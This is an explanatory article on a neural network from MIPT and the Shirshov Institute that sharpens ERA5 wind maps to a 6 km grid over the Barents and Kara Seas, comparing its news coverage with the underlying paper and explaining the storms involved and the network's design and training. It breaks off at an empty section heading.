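# The MIPT neural network for high-resolution Arctic storm winds

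## What did MIPT announce, and what does the system do?

The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and the Russian Academy of Sciences' Shirshov Institute of Oceanology have developed a neural network that adds detail to wind maps of the Barents and Kara Seas, the two Arctic seas on either side of the Novaya Zemlya archipelago. The network turns a coarse wind map for a given hour into a finer map of the same area and hour. It was trained on seven years of detailed weather simulations. Its developers intend it for shipping, ports and offshore oil and gas platforms.

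On 15 June 2026 the Russian news agency TASS, citing MIPT's Center for Scientific Communication, reported that Russian scientists had developed an AI algorithm to predict extreme weather in the Russian Arctic. According to TASS, the algorithm works on a grid of 6 by 6 km, about five times finer than those of global climate models, and took 17 hours to train. Its results are "generally comparable" in quality to those of an established physics-based weather model, and it produces a year of winds in 10 minutes, while that model needs about 10 hours. TASS also reported that the algorithm predicts squalls and wave heights in the Barents Sea particularly well, enough for the researchers to recommend it for storm warnings. Mikhail Krinitskiy (spelled Krinitsky by TASS), who heads MIPT's machine learning laboratory for the geosciences, said the team had "proven that the neural network captures key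 properties of polar mesocyclones", which are small, short-lived cyclones up to about 1,000 km across that form over cold seas.

The fullest account of the network is a paper from a year earlier, *Assessment of Atmospheric Dynamics Based on Neural Network Downscaling of Near-Surface Wind* (Rezvov, Krinitskiy and Gavrikov, 2025). It supports a narrower description of the system than the news reports gave.

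### Reanalysis, regional models and downscaling

Weather stations in the Arctic are few and unevenly spread, so measurements alone cannot give a complete record of past winds there. The usual substitute is a reanalysis, a gridded record of past weather. To produce one, a weather centre runs one version of its forecasting model over past decades and keeps correcting it towards the observations that stations, ships, balloons and satellites made at the time. The model fills the gaps between observations, so the record has a value at every grid point, including over sea where nobody measured anything. ERA5, the global reanalysis from the European weather centre ECMWF, is hourly, goes back about eight decades and has a grid spacing of about 31 km.

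The Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF) is a physics-based model that researchers usually run over a limited region. It divides the air above that region into cells and solves equations for how the air moves, warms and cools in short time steps. Covering only one region takes less computing power, so the cells can be much smaller than in a global model. But researchers must supply the starting state and the weather that arrives at the region's edges.

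For the Barents and Kara Seas, Rezvov and colleagues took both from the analyses of the Global Forecast System, the US government's global weather model, and ran WRF on a 6 km grid for the years 2015 to 2023. This was a hindcast, a simulation of a past period. Over that many years, an unconstrained model would drift away from the actual weather, so the team used the analyses to constrain atmospheric features larger than 500 km and had WRF simulate the smaller disturbances freely.

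Downscaling means deriving fine-grid fields from coarse-grid ones, and it has two main forms. Dynamical downscaling uses the coarse data as starting and boundary conditions for a regional model such as WRF, which calculates the finer detail from the physics, taking mountains and coastlines into account. Krinitskiy, Elizarov and colleagues called this the "gold standard" in *Downscaling of surface wind speed over the North Atlantic* (2020), but noted that it requires a lot of computation.

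Statistical downscaling replaces the equations with a relation fitted to past data. Researchers collect many past hours for which they have both a coarse map and a fine one, fit a relation between the two, and apply it to hours for which they have only the coarse map. The relation can be a classical regression or, as at MIPT, a neural network. The fine maps used for fitting have to be produced first. Here they came from WRF, so the statistical method still depends on years of output from a model that takes more computing power to run.

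The "five times" in the announcement is the ratio of ERA5's grid spacing to the network's, 31 km to 6 km, or about 5.2. One ERA5 square (961 km²) covers as much ground as about 27 of the network's squares (36 km² each). The network's map has 58,800 points (210 by 280) and spans roughly 1,260 by 1,680 km, an area that ERA5 covers with only about 2,200 squares. TASS referred to global climate models, but the ratio is specific to ERA5. Some low-resolution models have grid spacings of hundreds of kilometres, and the factor would be larger for those.

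More grid points don't necessarily mean more information. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in a finer grid with weighted averages of the four nearest coarse values, would also turn 2,200 numbers into 58,800, but the map would be as smooth as before. Because interpolation takes very little computation, the network is useful only if the detail it adds brings the map closer to the true wind than interpolation does. Rezvov and colleagues therefore use interpolation as the baseline for judging the network.

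### Where the news reports and the paper differ

ERA5 is the network's input, though a reader of the news reports could easily take ERA5 and WRF for two rival systems. In December 2025, TASS's first story on the network, *Newly-developed AI system forecasts extreme winds in Arctic*, described it as having "significantly surpassed" ERA5 in predicting vortices. The comparison therefore shows that the network's output resembles WRF more closely than its input does, which is a weaker claim than outperforming a competing forecast.

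The network was trained to reproduce WRF output, and most of the tests also compare it with WRF output. This output is simulated and has its own errors, though TASS called it "accurate data" in June. Close agreement with it therefore shows mainly that the network has learned to imitate WRF. The paper has far fewer comparisons with instrument measurements. When Krinitskiy said in December that the network "shows storms that other approaches do not reproduce", he can hardly have been including WRF among those approaches, since the network learned from WRF's output.

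The network also covers only part of the Russian Arctic, the Barents and Kara Seas, as TASS correctly reported in December. The Russian Arctic extends east to the Bering Strait and includes the Laptev, East Siberian and Chukchi Seas. Extending the method to those seas would presumably require training on new WRF runs for that area, because the relation between coarse and fine winds depends on the local coast and mountains.

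TASS mentioned eight decades of ERA5 data in June, which is the length of the whole archive. Rezvov and colleagues used nine years of it. They trained the network on data from 2015 to 2021, used 2022 to check the training and kept 2023 for testing. Someone could run the network on ERA5 maps from the 1950s, but the paper has no results for years before 2015.

The paper contains no separate test of squalls, and the network does not calculate waves; the team fed the network's winds into a separate wave model. The word "predict" is the most misleading part of the coverage. In the published work, it means adding detail to an existing coarse map of a given hour, and the ERA5 maps used for this describe past weather.

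### From the 2025 paper to the 2026 announcement

The group had worked on wind downscaling for years before this paper. In their 2020 presentation, Krinitskiy and colleagues used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fine-resolution maps and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *Comparison of AI-based approaches for statistical downscaling of surface wind fields* (Rezvov, Krinitskiy and colleagues, 2021) compared several AI methods. Both projects concerned the North Atlantic.

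Vadim Rezvov, Krinitskiy and Alexander Gavrikov developed the Arctic network under an agreement with MIPT. They evaluated it with support from the Shirshov Institute's state funding and ran their WRF timing experiments on that institute's computers. Rezvov and Krinitskiy have positions at both MIPT and the Shirshov Institute, and Gavrikov is at the Shirshov Institute. TASS credited both institutes in December and only MIPT in June.

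They submitted the paper to the Russian *Journal of Oceanological Research* on 9 April 2025. The journal has published the two anonymous reviews, and the reviewers disagreed. In *Review No. 1* (2025), dated 29 April, the reviewer saw the novelty in a more efficient way of getting detailed wind data and recommended acceptance without major changes. In *Review No. 2* (2025), dated 2 June, the reviewer wrote that there were apparently few new results and complained that the authors had not explained how their approach differed from others. This reviewer found the work "not bad" but carelessly described, and wanted another round of review before publication.

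Some of the second reviewer's objections affect how much the paper can prove. The manuscript did not explain how the team had produced its WRF data. Its main table of errors also gave no figure for ERA5 without the network, so readers could not tell from it how much the network helped. The authors added the explanation and the figure. The reviewer also asked why the team treated a simulation as the truth when the analyses used to start it were available. The authors agreed that they could have used such data, but said they had chosen to test this particular pairing of coarse and fine fields and expected a network to learn the relation for other pairings too. Their reply supports the method in general but does not establish how accurate the WRF winds are.

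The reviewer also objected to the manuscript's claim that global models predict extreme weather on this small scale poorly. The reviewer listed it among claims that were unsupported, and in some cases wrong, and cited work in which global models with fine grids do represent such systems. In the published version, the authors accept this and claim only that low-resolution global reanalyses may not represent them reliably enough. TASS repeated the broader claim in December, telling its readers that global models "can barely 'see' small atmospheric vortices".

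The journal accepted the paper on 28 June 2025 and published it two days later. A talk on the work followed on 3 July at a Moscow conference on deep learning in computational physics, with slides by Rezvov and Krinitskiy (2025), *Neural-Network Spatial Downscaling of Near-Surface Wind Fields over the Barents and Kara Seas*. A second paper, in English and with nearly the same title as the talk, was submitted to the *Moscow University Physics Bulletin*. In an undated letter to Rezvov, Yu. V. Vladimirova of the journal's editorial office confirmed that it would appear in a special issue in 2025.

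TASS followed with its first report on 3 December 2025. It reported that the network runs at more than 50 times the speed of physical models, and highlighted its ability to reproduce the Novaya Zemlya bora, a violent cold wind that falls from the archipelago's mountains onto the sea. Other outlets repeated the story, including www1.ru in *MIPT Creates Neural Network That Predicts Strong Winds in the Arctic* (2025).

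The programme of a 2026 joint meeting of Japanese and American geoscientists near Tokyo listed an invited talk for 24 May, *Neural Network Based Reconstruction of Mesoscale Atmospheric Dynamics*, by Rezvov, Krinitskiy and colleagues (2026). Vasilisa Koshkina, of the same two institutes, was an additional author. "Mesoscale" refers to weather features from a few kilometres to several hundred kilometres across. The word "reconstruction" in the title fits the published work better than "forecast" does.

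The second round of publicity came less than three weeks later. TASS had published the story in Russian by 11 June, when Ferra.ru summarised it in *В России создали ИИ для прогноза штормов в Арктике* (2026). Ferra.ru wrote above its summary that calculations would be "hundreds" of times faster, but the figures in the article, 10 minutes against 10 hours, give a factor of 60. TASS published an English version on 15 June. Neither outlet named a scientific paper as the source, but the 6 km grid, the 17 hours of training and both calculation times match the paper of June 2025, so the announcement most likely concerns the network in that paper. Newer work, such as the material for the talk in Japan, may have contributed, though none of the published figures depend on it.

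## Which Arctic storms do global datasets miss, and why?

Rezvov and colleagues proposed judging a wind map of this region by how well it reproduces polar mesocyclones and the Novaya Zemlya bora. Both begin with cold air moving over a warmer sea, and both are small compared with the low-pressure systems on an ordinary weather map, which are 500 km to more than 2,500 km across. A dangerous polar mesocyclone may be only 200 km across, and the bora blows along a single mountainous coast.

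### How a polar mesocyclone forms

In winter the air over Arctic sea ice becomes very cold because the ice insulates it from the water below. When wind carries this air past the ice edge, it moves over open sea that is sometimes 10°C warmer than the air. The water warms and moistens the lowest layer of air, which becomes lighter than the cold air above and rises while colder air sinks to replace it. Rezvov and colleagues described this overturning, called convection, as the key process. As the rising air cools, its vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which helps the air keep rising.

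The rising air lowers the pressure at the surface. Surrounding air flows in, the Earth's rotation bends it into a spiral, and it spins faster as it nears the centre. The stronger wind also draws more heat and moisture from the sea, so the storm can grow quickly.

The convection needs cold air through several kilometres of the atmosphere. *A global climatology of polar lows investigated for local differences and wind-shear environments* (Stoll, 2022) used ERA5 to catalogue polar lows worldwide from 1979 to 2020. In the Northern Hemisphere, the sea beneath them was typically about 44°C warmer than the air some 5 km up. Many of these storms also draw energy from the contrast between cold and milder air lying side by side, as larger cyclones do, and some develop from an older disturbance such as a weather front.

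Polar lows are the intense members of this family. The most widely accepted definition, a deliberately loose one from 2003, describes a small but fairly intense cyclone that forms over the sea, on the polar side of the main boundary between polar and milder air. The cyclone is roughly 200 to 1,000 km across, with surface winds near or above 15 m/s, which is gale force. Levkovskaya's (2024) slides on finding such storms with machine learning give a formation time of 3 to 6 hours and a lifetime of 6 to 36 hours. The typical polar low in Stoll's catalogue lasted about 20 hours, and its region of strong rotation was about 300 km across. Polar lows weaken slowly over land because they no longer have warm water beneath them.

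### How many polar lows there are

Forecasters in Norway have recorded polar lows since 2000. Using their record and satellite images, Noer, Saetra and colleagues counted an average of 12 a year, with a peak of 2.8 in January (*A climatological study of polar lows in the Nordic Seas*, 2011). An earlier study based on weather charts had found fewer, probably because the charts contained very little information from the open ocean. *Polar low tracks over the Nordic Seas* (Rojo and colleagues, 2015) counted 14 per winter, and The Barents Observer reported 13 to 14 a year in *A deadly polar low*. The storms form mainly over the Greenland and Norwegian Seas in October and November, and increasingly over the Barents Sea later in the winter.

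These figures count events, each of which can include several lows at once, and they depend heavily on who is counting. One of the five lists that Stoll compared has 637 polar lows for 1995 to 2009, or about 45 per winter, mostly north of 70°N. He took the high number as a sign that the list includes weaker systems. However, when he used another list as the reference, this list lacked 78% of the polar lows in it. A figure of 12 to 14 a year is therefore best read as a count of the clear cases that forecasters would agree on.

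The Kara Sea has far fewer polar lows. Stoll did not give a yearly count for it, but he calculated how long a given place spends within 200 km of a polar low. Between Norway and Svalbard, the busiest area in the world for polar lows, it is about four days a year. In the Kara Sea it is a few hours a year, which he equated to roughly one polar low per decade at any given location. Ice covers that sea for most of the year, so cold air has little open water to cross in the months when polar lows form.

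### The Novaya Zemlya bora

The bora occurs because the mountains of Novaya Zemlya separate two very different seas. The Kara Sea is mostly frozen, and the air above it is cold and stable, meaning that air pushed upwards is heavier than the air around it and sinks back. The Barents Sea receives warm water from the North Atlantic and is ice-free for most of the year, so the air above it is warmer and mixes easily.

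East or south-east winds push cold Kara Sea air against the eastern slopes. This air is stable and therefore hard to lift, so the mountains partly block it. The air that does cross the ridge is denser than the air on the far side and rushes down the western slope onto the Barents Sea. Efimov and Komarovskaya (2017), in *Formation of the Novaya Zemlya Bora*, identified the stable layer over the Kara Sea as the main condition for this wind. West winds produce no bora in winter because the air arriving from the Barents Sea is only weakly stable and the mountains hardly block it.

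Boras are more frequent than polar lows in this area. *Automatic Identification of the Novaya Zemlya Bora Wind* (Koshkina, Gavrikov and Tilinina, 2024) describes a method for finding them in gridded data and analyses about 220 from 2015 to 2023, or roughly 24 a year.

### Who is exposed, and who is measuring

Polar lows bring heavy snow, poor visibility and high waves along with the wind. Ice can also build up on ships and aircraft. On ships, it comes mostly from freezing spray, and enough ice high on a small vessel can capsize it. Rezvov and colleagues listed navigation and offshore oil and gas installations among those at risk, and mentioned traffic on the Northern Sea Route, the shipping lane along Russia's Arctic coast. The bora mainly endangers port buildings and ships on the western side of Novaya Zemlya.

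Weather stations are scarcest at sea. For their study of wind trends, *Extreme Wind Speed Long-Term Trends Evaluation in the Russian Arctic*, Platonov, Kozlov and Boiko (2023) had 95 Russian weather stations, some of them far inland, in an area covering the Barents, Kara and Laptev Seas and a large part of northern Russia. They could not check their simulated wind climate over the open sea because there were no stations there. Ships and oil platforms supply some observations, but according to Rezvov and colleagues, the most detailed studies of wind conditions in the Barents Sea are still in a Soviet reference series published more than thirty years ago.

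### Are these storms becoming more frequent?

According to Levkovskaya's slides, more open water in the Arctic leads to more polar mesocyclones. This is plausible because retreating ice exposes new areas of sea, but the evidence is mixed.

In Stoll's catalogue, polar-low activity in the Northern Hemisphere rose by 7.5 days per decade between 1979 and 2020, compared with an average of 172 days a year (two simultaneous lows count twice). More than half of the increase was in the Nordic Seas. Stoll advised caution about the trend, which was no longer statistically significant when he required a larger temperature difference between the sea and the air high above it. Earlier studies had found no change over the North Atlantic, and some climate projections show fewer polar lows in a warmer world. A shift in location has a clearer physical basis, because in the simulations for *Polar low variability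 and future projections for the Nordic and Barents Seas*, the areas where polar lows form move north as the ice retreats.

Strong winds in general have not increased across the region either. Platonov and colleagues studied 1980 to 2016 using a regional hindcast with a grid of about 12 km. In January, the wind speed exceeded only 1% of the time fell by up to 2.5 m/s over the Barents Sea. Average winds rose by up to 0.4 m/s over the northern Kara Sea, where ice loss has been especially large. At Malye Karmakuly, a station on Novaya Zemlya known for its high winds, they found no significant trend in the yearly maximum, so these results give little support to the claim that boras are getting stronger.

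### Why a coarse grid weakens small storms

A weather model with 31 km cells cannot properly represent a storm 31 km across. A wave needs at least two cells, one for the crest and one for the trough. In practice it needs several more, because numerical methods are inaccurate for features only a few cells wide and models are designed to damp variations near the size of a cell. A model's effective resolution is the size of the smallest feature it represents at full strength.

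Abdalla, Isaksen and colleagues (2013), in *Effective spectral resolution of ECMWF atmospheric forecast models*, measured effective resolution for winds over the ocean. They took a year of wind measurements from a satellite radar, in 685 stretches of 7,168 km each, and separated the variations along each stretch into waves of different lengths. They did the same with model winds. For a model with a grid of about 16 km, the modelled and measured variations matched down to wavelengths of about 120 km, below which the model's were too weak. The limit was about eight grid spacings for other grid sizes too. Down to three to five spacings, the model still had at least half of the observed variability, which the researchers considered useful information.

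In a polar low 200 km across, the wind blows in opposite directions on the two sides, so the low's diameter corresponds roughly to one wavelength.

| Grid spacing | Cells across the low | Cells covering its area | Smallest feature at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 km (ERA5) | 6.5 | 33 | about 250 km |
| 16 km | 12.5 | 123 | about 120 km |
| 6 km (WRF and the network) | 33 | 873 | about 50 km |

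The low is large enough to appear in ERA5, which should retain half of the variability down to scales of about 90 to 155 km, but too small to appear at full strength. WRF's 6 km grid is easily fine enough to represent it. For the network, the figures describe only the grid, since extra grid points do not guarantee extra detail.

Averaging over large grid cells weakens a storm's strongest winds more than the storm as a whole. If a 12 km wide band of 25 m/s wind crosses an area of 15 m/s wind, the average over a 31 km cell is about 19 m/s, and a captain or platform operator would see a gale in the data instead of a storm. Two 6 km cells could hold the full 25 m/s.

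A coarse grid also distorts the terrain that causes the bora. Each cell has one average height for the land inside it, which lowers the peaks, fills in the valleys and makes the slopes gentler. Novaya Zemlya is roughly 100 km wide, so it spans about three ERA5 cells, compared with about 17 cells on a 6 km grid. A lower, smoother ridge blocks less of the cold air, and part of the steep descent that produces the strongest wind is missing. The grid also blurs the coastline, where the change from land to sea affects the wind near a port.

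### What ERA5 does contain

Global models do not necessarily miss such storms altogether. *Review No. 2* objected to the claim that they do, partly on the basis of a global model whose grid of about 16 km is fine enough to describe features of about 120 km. Moreno-Chamarro, Arsouze and colleagues (2025) present the model in *The very-high-resolution configuration of the EC-Earth global model for HighResMIP*. The 120 km figure, which they took from Abdalla and colleagues, is an estimate from wind patterns over the ocean, not from a count of storms. A 200 km polar low is well above that limit, which supports the reviewer's objection. The limits for two coarser versions of the same model are about 280 km and 600 km. ECMWF had already been using a 16 km grid for its global forecasts since January 2010.

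ERA5 is coarser than that, and estimates of its effective resolution vary widely. In *Wind kinetic energy climatology and effective resolution for the ERA5 reanalysis*, Bolgiani, Calvo-Sancho and colleagues (2022) put the theoretical value at about 260 km. But when they analysed ERA5 winds about 5 km above the surface, the variations in polar latitudes were already too weak at scales of 1,000 to 1,200 km. That result is a poor guide to storms near the sea surface, because their reference curve comes from observations at altitudes of 9 to 14 km. It is also hard to reconcile with the number of polar lows that researchers have found in ERA5.

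Those counts are the more direct evidence, and they have improved with each generation of reanalysis. Stoll cited a study of 29 known polar lows in which ECMWF's ERA-40 contained 6 and its successor, ERA-Interim, contained 13. Before his 2022 catalogue, Stoll and other researchers searched ERA5 and found 93% of the polar-low events they looked for and 83% of the individual centres. In the catalogue, an average of 68% of the storms in the five lists had a match in ERA5, meaning that an ERA5 cyclone lay within 150 km of the storm for at least half of its recorded positions. Allowing 250 km raised this to 73%.

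Errors in ERA5 explain only part of the unmatched third. Some of the storms may be too weak or in the wrong place in the reanalysis, but the tracking program also misses some, and the lists contain errors and doubtful cases. Stoll could not say how much each of these contributed. ERA5 probably lacks between a few per cent and a third of recorded polar lows, so most are already in the data the network receives.

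There is better evidence that the finer grid matters for how strong the storms' winds are. Koshkina and colleagues compared boras in ERA5 and in a WRF simulation of the same years, apparently the one used to train the network. The general pattern was the same in both, but the boras were stronger and lasted longer in WRF. A better-defined ridge would be expected to have this effect, though WRF's winds are also simulated rather than measured.

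Measurements suggest that even a model with a fairly fine grid can underestimate the strongest winds. The 12 km hindcast that Platonov and colleagues used produced strong winds more often over the Barents Sea and around Novaya Zemlya than the global reanalysis that drove it. In an earlier check against stations and satellites, the hindcast reproduced average winds well but underestimated the extremes by up to 8 to 10 m/s.

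## How does the network turn coarse data into 6 km winds?

For each hour, the network takes seven ERA5 maps that the team has already interpolated onto the 6 km grid. It calculates a correction for every point, and adding the corrections to the interpolated maps gives the final result. The network sharpens the maps without changing the number of grid points. It learned these corrections from WRF's maps of the same hours.

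### The ERA5 input

Four of the seven variables describe wind. Rezvov and colleagues used the wind 10 m above the surface and at the level where air pressure is 850 hectopascals (hPa), roughly 1.5 km above the sea. At both heights, they split the wind into a west–east component (u) and a south–north component (v). A west wind of 10 m/s has u = 10 and v = 0, and wind speed is √(u² + v²). The other three variables are the air temperature at 2 m, the pressure at sea level and the temperature of the sea surface.

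All of these relate to the wind at 10 m. Pressure differences set the air in motion, and the gap between sea and air temperature indicates how strongly the sea is heating the air. Surface friction slows the wind much less at 850 hPa, so the wind there is a better guide to the broader flow. The second reviewer objected that wind at this height "cannot be considered near-surface", and the authors replied in *Review No. 2* that they regarded it as auxiliary data.

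ERA5 comes from a model with a grid spacing of about 31 km. Conference slides by Rezvov and Krinitskiy show that the team used the version with a point every 0.25° of latitude and longitude. These points are about 28 km apart from north to south, but at 75°N they are only about 7 km apart from west to east because meridians converge towards the pole. The closer spacing adds no detail, because the values come from the 31 km model.

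Bilinear interpolation then puts the ERA5 values on WRF's grid of 210 by 280 points, which gives 411,600 numbers for each hour. Höhlein, Kern and colleagues (2020) avoided this step in *A comparative study of convolutional neural network models for wind field downscaling*, which sharpened winds over central and southern Europe from 31 km to 9 km. They kept the original grid values so that interpolation would not destroy local detail. The Arctic team accepted some smoothing, but every ERA5 value now has a WRF value at the same point, so a correction can be calculated by subtraction.

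### The WRF target

The fine maps are hourly output from version 4.1 of WRF. This version is non-hydrostatic, meaning it calculates how air accelerates up and down. Simpler models treat gravity and vertical pressure differences as always balanced, an approximation that becomes less accurate as grid cells shrink to a few kilometres.

The team used spectral nudging to keep features larger than 500 km close to the Global Forecast System analyses. This technique separates the simulated fields into waves of different lengths and repeatedly pushes the long ones slightly towards the analyses. Because it adjusts only the long waves, a polar low 200 km across could develop freely inside WRF.

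Many processes are too small for 6 km grid cells to capture, so WRF estimates their combined effect with simplified formulas called physics schemes. The team chose RRTMG for sunlight and heat radiation, the Eta scheme for the air next to the surface, MYNN for turbulent mixing, a modified Kain–Fritsch scheme for convection, and WSM6 for cloud droplets, rain and snow.

Two of these choices can introduce errors that the network then learns. Convection is the key process in polar mesocyclones, but most individual convective clouds are too small for a 6 km grid, so WRF partly estimates their effect with the Kain–Fritsch scheme. WRF's lowest level is also about 30 m above the surface, so the 10 m wind is calculated from the simulated wind above, using a formula for how wind weakens towards the ground.

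This WRF run did not use ERA5. ECMWF and the US weather service analyse many of the same observations, so their maps should agree well on large systems, but they may disagree on the position of a small storm. WRF can also move the storm, because nothing constrains it at that scale. If a polar low is 50 km further east in WRF than in ERA5, the network's correction for that hour has to include moving the storm, even though the ERA5 map may contain nothing to indicate this.

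*Algorithmic Hallucinations of Near-Surface Winds* (2023) describes networks whose input and target data matched more closely. They were trained on WRF winds over the United States, from simulations driven by ERA-Interim, the same reanalysis that supplied the coarse input. When the researchers substituted ERA5 for some of the input, they had to assume that any mismatch was small. The Arctic network relies on the same kind of assumption for all its input.

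### The layers of the U-Net

The network is a U-Net, a design that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced in 2015 for medical images. An encoder shrinks the image in several steps, a decoder rebuilds it in the same number of steps, and direct connections carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. The network's basic operation is convolution.

A convolution slides a small filter across the maps. At each point, a 3 by 3 filter multiplies the nine values centered there by nine weights and adds up the results. With seven input maps, the filter has 63 weights, plus one constant. For example, if the weights for the west–east wind are negative on the left and positive on the right, the result is large wherever that wind changes sharply from west to east. Training sets the weights. Each filter produces one new map, called a channel, and a layer has many filters.

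The network applies the same filter everywhere on the map, which keeps the number of weights low. Höhlein and colleagues explained that this makes a network less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

Several weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single, larger weighted sum, so stacking convolutions alone would achieve little. The network therefore applies a nonlinear activation function between layers. The input block uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder and decoder use Mish, z · tanh(ln(1 + eᶻ)), a smoother function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. For example, it turns 2 into about 1.94 and −1 into about −0.30.

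The data pass through the network in this order:

1. The input block applies two convolutional layers to the seven ERA5 maps.
2. Each of the four encoder blocks applies three convolutional layers, increases the number of channels and then shrinks the maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small square.
3. The bottleneck processes the maps at their smallest size.
4. Each of the four decoder blocks enlarges the maps by bilinear interpolation, joins them to the encoder maps that arrive through a skip connection, and applies three convolutional layers.
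5. The output layer applies a final convolution that reduces the many channels to the weather variables.

That makes 27 convolutional layers, not counting the bottleneck. The paper gives the map sizes only at the two ends, but the sizes in between can be calculated if each pooling step halves the maps, as is usual.

| Stage | Map size (points) | Approximate distance between points |
|---|---|---|
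| Input block | 210 × 280 | 6 km |
| After encoder block 1 | 105 × 140 | 12 km |
| After encoder block 2 | 52 × 70 | 24 km |
| After encoder block 3 | 26 × 35 | 48 km |
| After encoder block 4, and bottleneck | 13 × 17 | 96 km |
| After decoder block 1 | 26 × 35 | 48 km |
| After decoder block 2 | 52 × 70 | 24 km |
| After decoder block 3 | 105 × 140 | 12 km |
| After decoder block 4, and output | 210 × 280 | 6 km |

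Halving a map with an odd number of rows or columns drops one of them, so at two of its steps the decoder has to enlarge the maps to slightly more than twice their size.

Shrinking the maps lets the network use information from far away. A 3 by 3 filter spans only 18 km on the original grid, but almost 300 km at the bottleneck. Through the earlier layers, each value that enters the bottleneck depends on an area of the original maps more than 600 km across, which is enough to cover a whole polar low or the wind on both sides of Novaya Zemlya.

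The bottleneck loses spatial detail because it has only 221 points per channel, compared with 58,800 on the full grid. It may hold the information that a strong cyclone lies near a coast without preserving exactly where the wind changes. The skip connections restore this detail by copying maps from the encoder to the decoder stage of the same size. In an earlier talk, Rezvov (2022) said they also make training more stable and help the network find relationships at different spatial scales.

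The paper doesn't give the number of channels or the total number of weights, although the second reviewer suggested adding the latter. Without these figures, other researchers could build a similar network but not an identical one. For comparison, the network in *Inpainting U-Net for seamless pedestrian-level wind prediction across urban morphologies* (2026), which has a similar layout but predicts winds between buildings, starts with 16 channels.

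### Learning a correction

Let x be the interpolated ERA5 maps for one hour and y the WRF maps for the same hour. The network is a function f with adjustable weights θ, and its output f(x, θ) has the same grid as x. Training adjusts θ so that this output approximates the difference between the two datasets:

f(x, θ) ≈ y − x

Adding the output to the ERA5 maps gives the downscaled maps:

y* = x + f(x, θ)

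This approach is called residual learning because the network produces only what remains after subtracting the input. Rezvov and colleagues compared it to statistical correction, in which forecasters adjust a model's output according to its past errors. Residual learning spares the network from reproducing the large-scale weather, which is already in x. Where ERA5 and WRF agree, the correct output is zero. A network that had learned nothing and always gave zero would match the interpolation baseline.

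The following numbers are invented to show the calculation at one point off the western coast of Novaya Zemlya during a bora.

| | u (m/s) | v (m/s) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated ERA5, x | −9.0 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| WRF, y | −15.0 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Ideal correction, y − x | −6.0 | 1.0 | |
| Network's correction, f(x, θ) | −4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Downscaled wind, y* | −13.5 | 4.5 | 14.2 |

The negative u means the wind blows towards the west. In this example, the network reduces interpolation's shortfalls from 6 to 1.5 m/s in the westward wind and from 1 to 0.5 m/s in the northward wind. In actual use, WRF's values would be unavailable and the network would calculate the correction from the ERA5 maps alone.

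The network works with rescaled values instead of metres per second, degrees and hectopascals. For each variable, the team subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread. This puts the variables on a comparable scale, so that none dominates the training just because its unit produces larger numbers. The team used the same mean and standard deviation for each variable in ERA5 and WRF. If the standard deviation of u were 6 m/s, the ideal correction of −6 m/s in the example would become −1.

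### Three ways to measure the error

During training, a loss function summarises the network's error in one number, which the training procedure tries to reduce. The team tested three loss functions, all based on mean squared error. For each variable, the calculation takes the difference between the ideal correction and the network's correction at every point, squares it and averages over all 58,800 points:

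m = ⟨(y − x − f(x, θ))²⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average over the grid. This gives one value of m for each variable. The loss combines these values as the length of a vector, which for all seven variables is:

L = √(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₇²)

This gives more weight to the variables with the largest errors than simple addition would. If two variables had errors of 0.3 and 0.4, the loss would be 0.5, and a small reduction in the larger error would lower the loss by a third more than the same reduction in the smaller one.

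The three versions differ in which variables they include:

- MSE-all uses all seven.
- MSE-UV850 uses the four wind components, at 10 m and at 850 hPa.
- MSE-UV uses only the two components of the 10 m wind.

Every version of the network receives all seven variables as input. The team wanted to improve wind, but the first version treats temperature and pressure as equally important, so they introduced the second. MSE-UV850 gave the smallest average wind errors, and the team used it for further analysis. Its temperature and pressure maps are unreliable because training did not penalize errors in them.

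Training with squared error also limits how sharp the winds can be. Suppose that similar ERA5 maps correspond equally often to WRF winds of 10 m/s and 20 m/s at some point. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is 15 m/s, which matches neither. Where ERA5 does not determine the position or strength of a small storm, training therefore favours a blurred average of the possibilities, with weaker peaks. Generative networks such as those in *Algorithmic Hallucinations of Near-Surface Winds* are trained differently and can produce sharper detail.

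None of the three versions gives storms extra weight either. A polar low 200 km across covers only about 1.5% of the grid. Squaring the errors makes large ones in the storm count more, but the loss still depends mostly on ordinary weather elsewhere, including over land.

### Training and the split of years

The training years, 2015 to 2021, contain 61,368 hourly pairs of maps. The validation year, 2022, and the test year, 2023, contain 8,760 each.

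Splitting the data by whole years matters because weather changes little from hour to hour. If the team had assigned hours to the three groups at random, a test map for 14:00 would often have had training maps for 13:00 and 15:00 beside it. The network could then have scored well by reproducing weather it had already processed, and the score would have overstated its performance on new weather. The team noted that atmospheric fields remain strongly correlated for several days, and that seasons repeat. With whole years, the training data cover every season equally, and only the days around New Year are close to data in another group.

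Only about a dozen clear polar lows occur each year across the Nordic and Barents Seas, so the single test year, 2023, probably has too few in the network's area to show how well it handles them in general.

Some of the paper's other tests also use data from outside 2023. Its examples of a polar mesocyclone and a bora are from February 2022, in the validation year, which developers normally use to monitor training and choose between versions. The comparison with measured waves covers October to December 2020. The team had already trained the network on WRF's winds for those months, so good results there are weaker evidence of how it would perform on new data. The slides by Rezvov and Krinitskiy also leave the line between validation and testing unclear, because they give 2022–2023 as the period for vortex counts that the paper attributes to 2023 alone.

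A little information also leaks between the groups. The team calculated the means and standard deviations for rescaling from the whole dataset, including 2023, although the paper calls for keeping information from the three groups separate. These values are usually calculated from the training years only. The leak is unlikely to have changed the results noticeably, because it involves only 14 numbers, two for each variable, and 2023 supplies only a ninth of the data used to calculate them.

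The team trained the network in PyTorch, a widely used software library. For each group of examples, PyTorch calculates the loss, then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would affect it. This effect, called the gradient, indicates which way to adjust the weight. An algorithm called Adam makes the adjustment, using running averages of each weight's recent gradients to choose its step size.

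The learning rate, which scales these steps, started at 10⁻⁴. Training lasted at least 150 epochs, or complete passes through the training data. Over 150 epochs, the network processed about 9.2 million hourly maps, counting repeats. Training could then continue until the learning rate had fallen to 10⁻⁹, when the weights hardly change. The paper is inconsistent here, since its estimate of 17 hours for training treats 150 epochs as the maximum.

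### What the team left out

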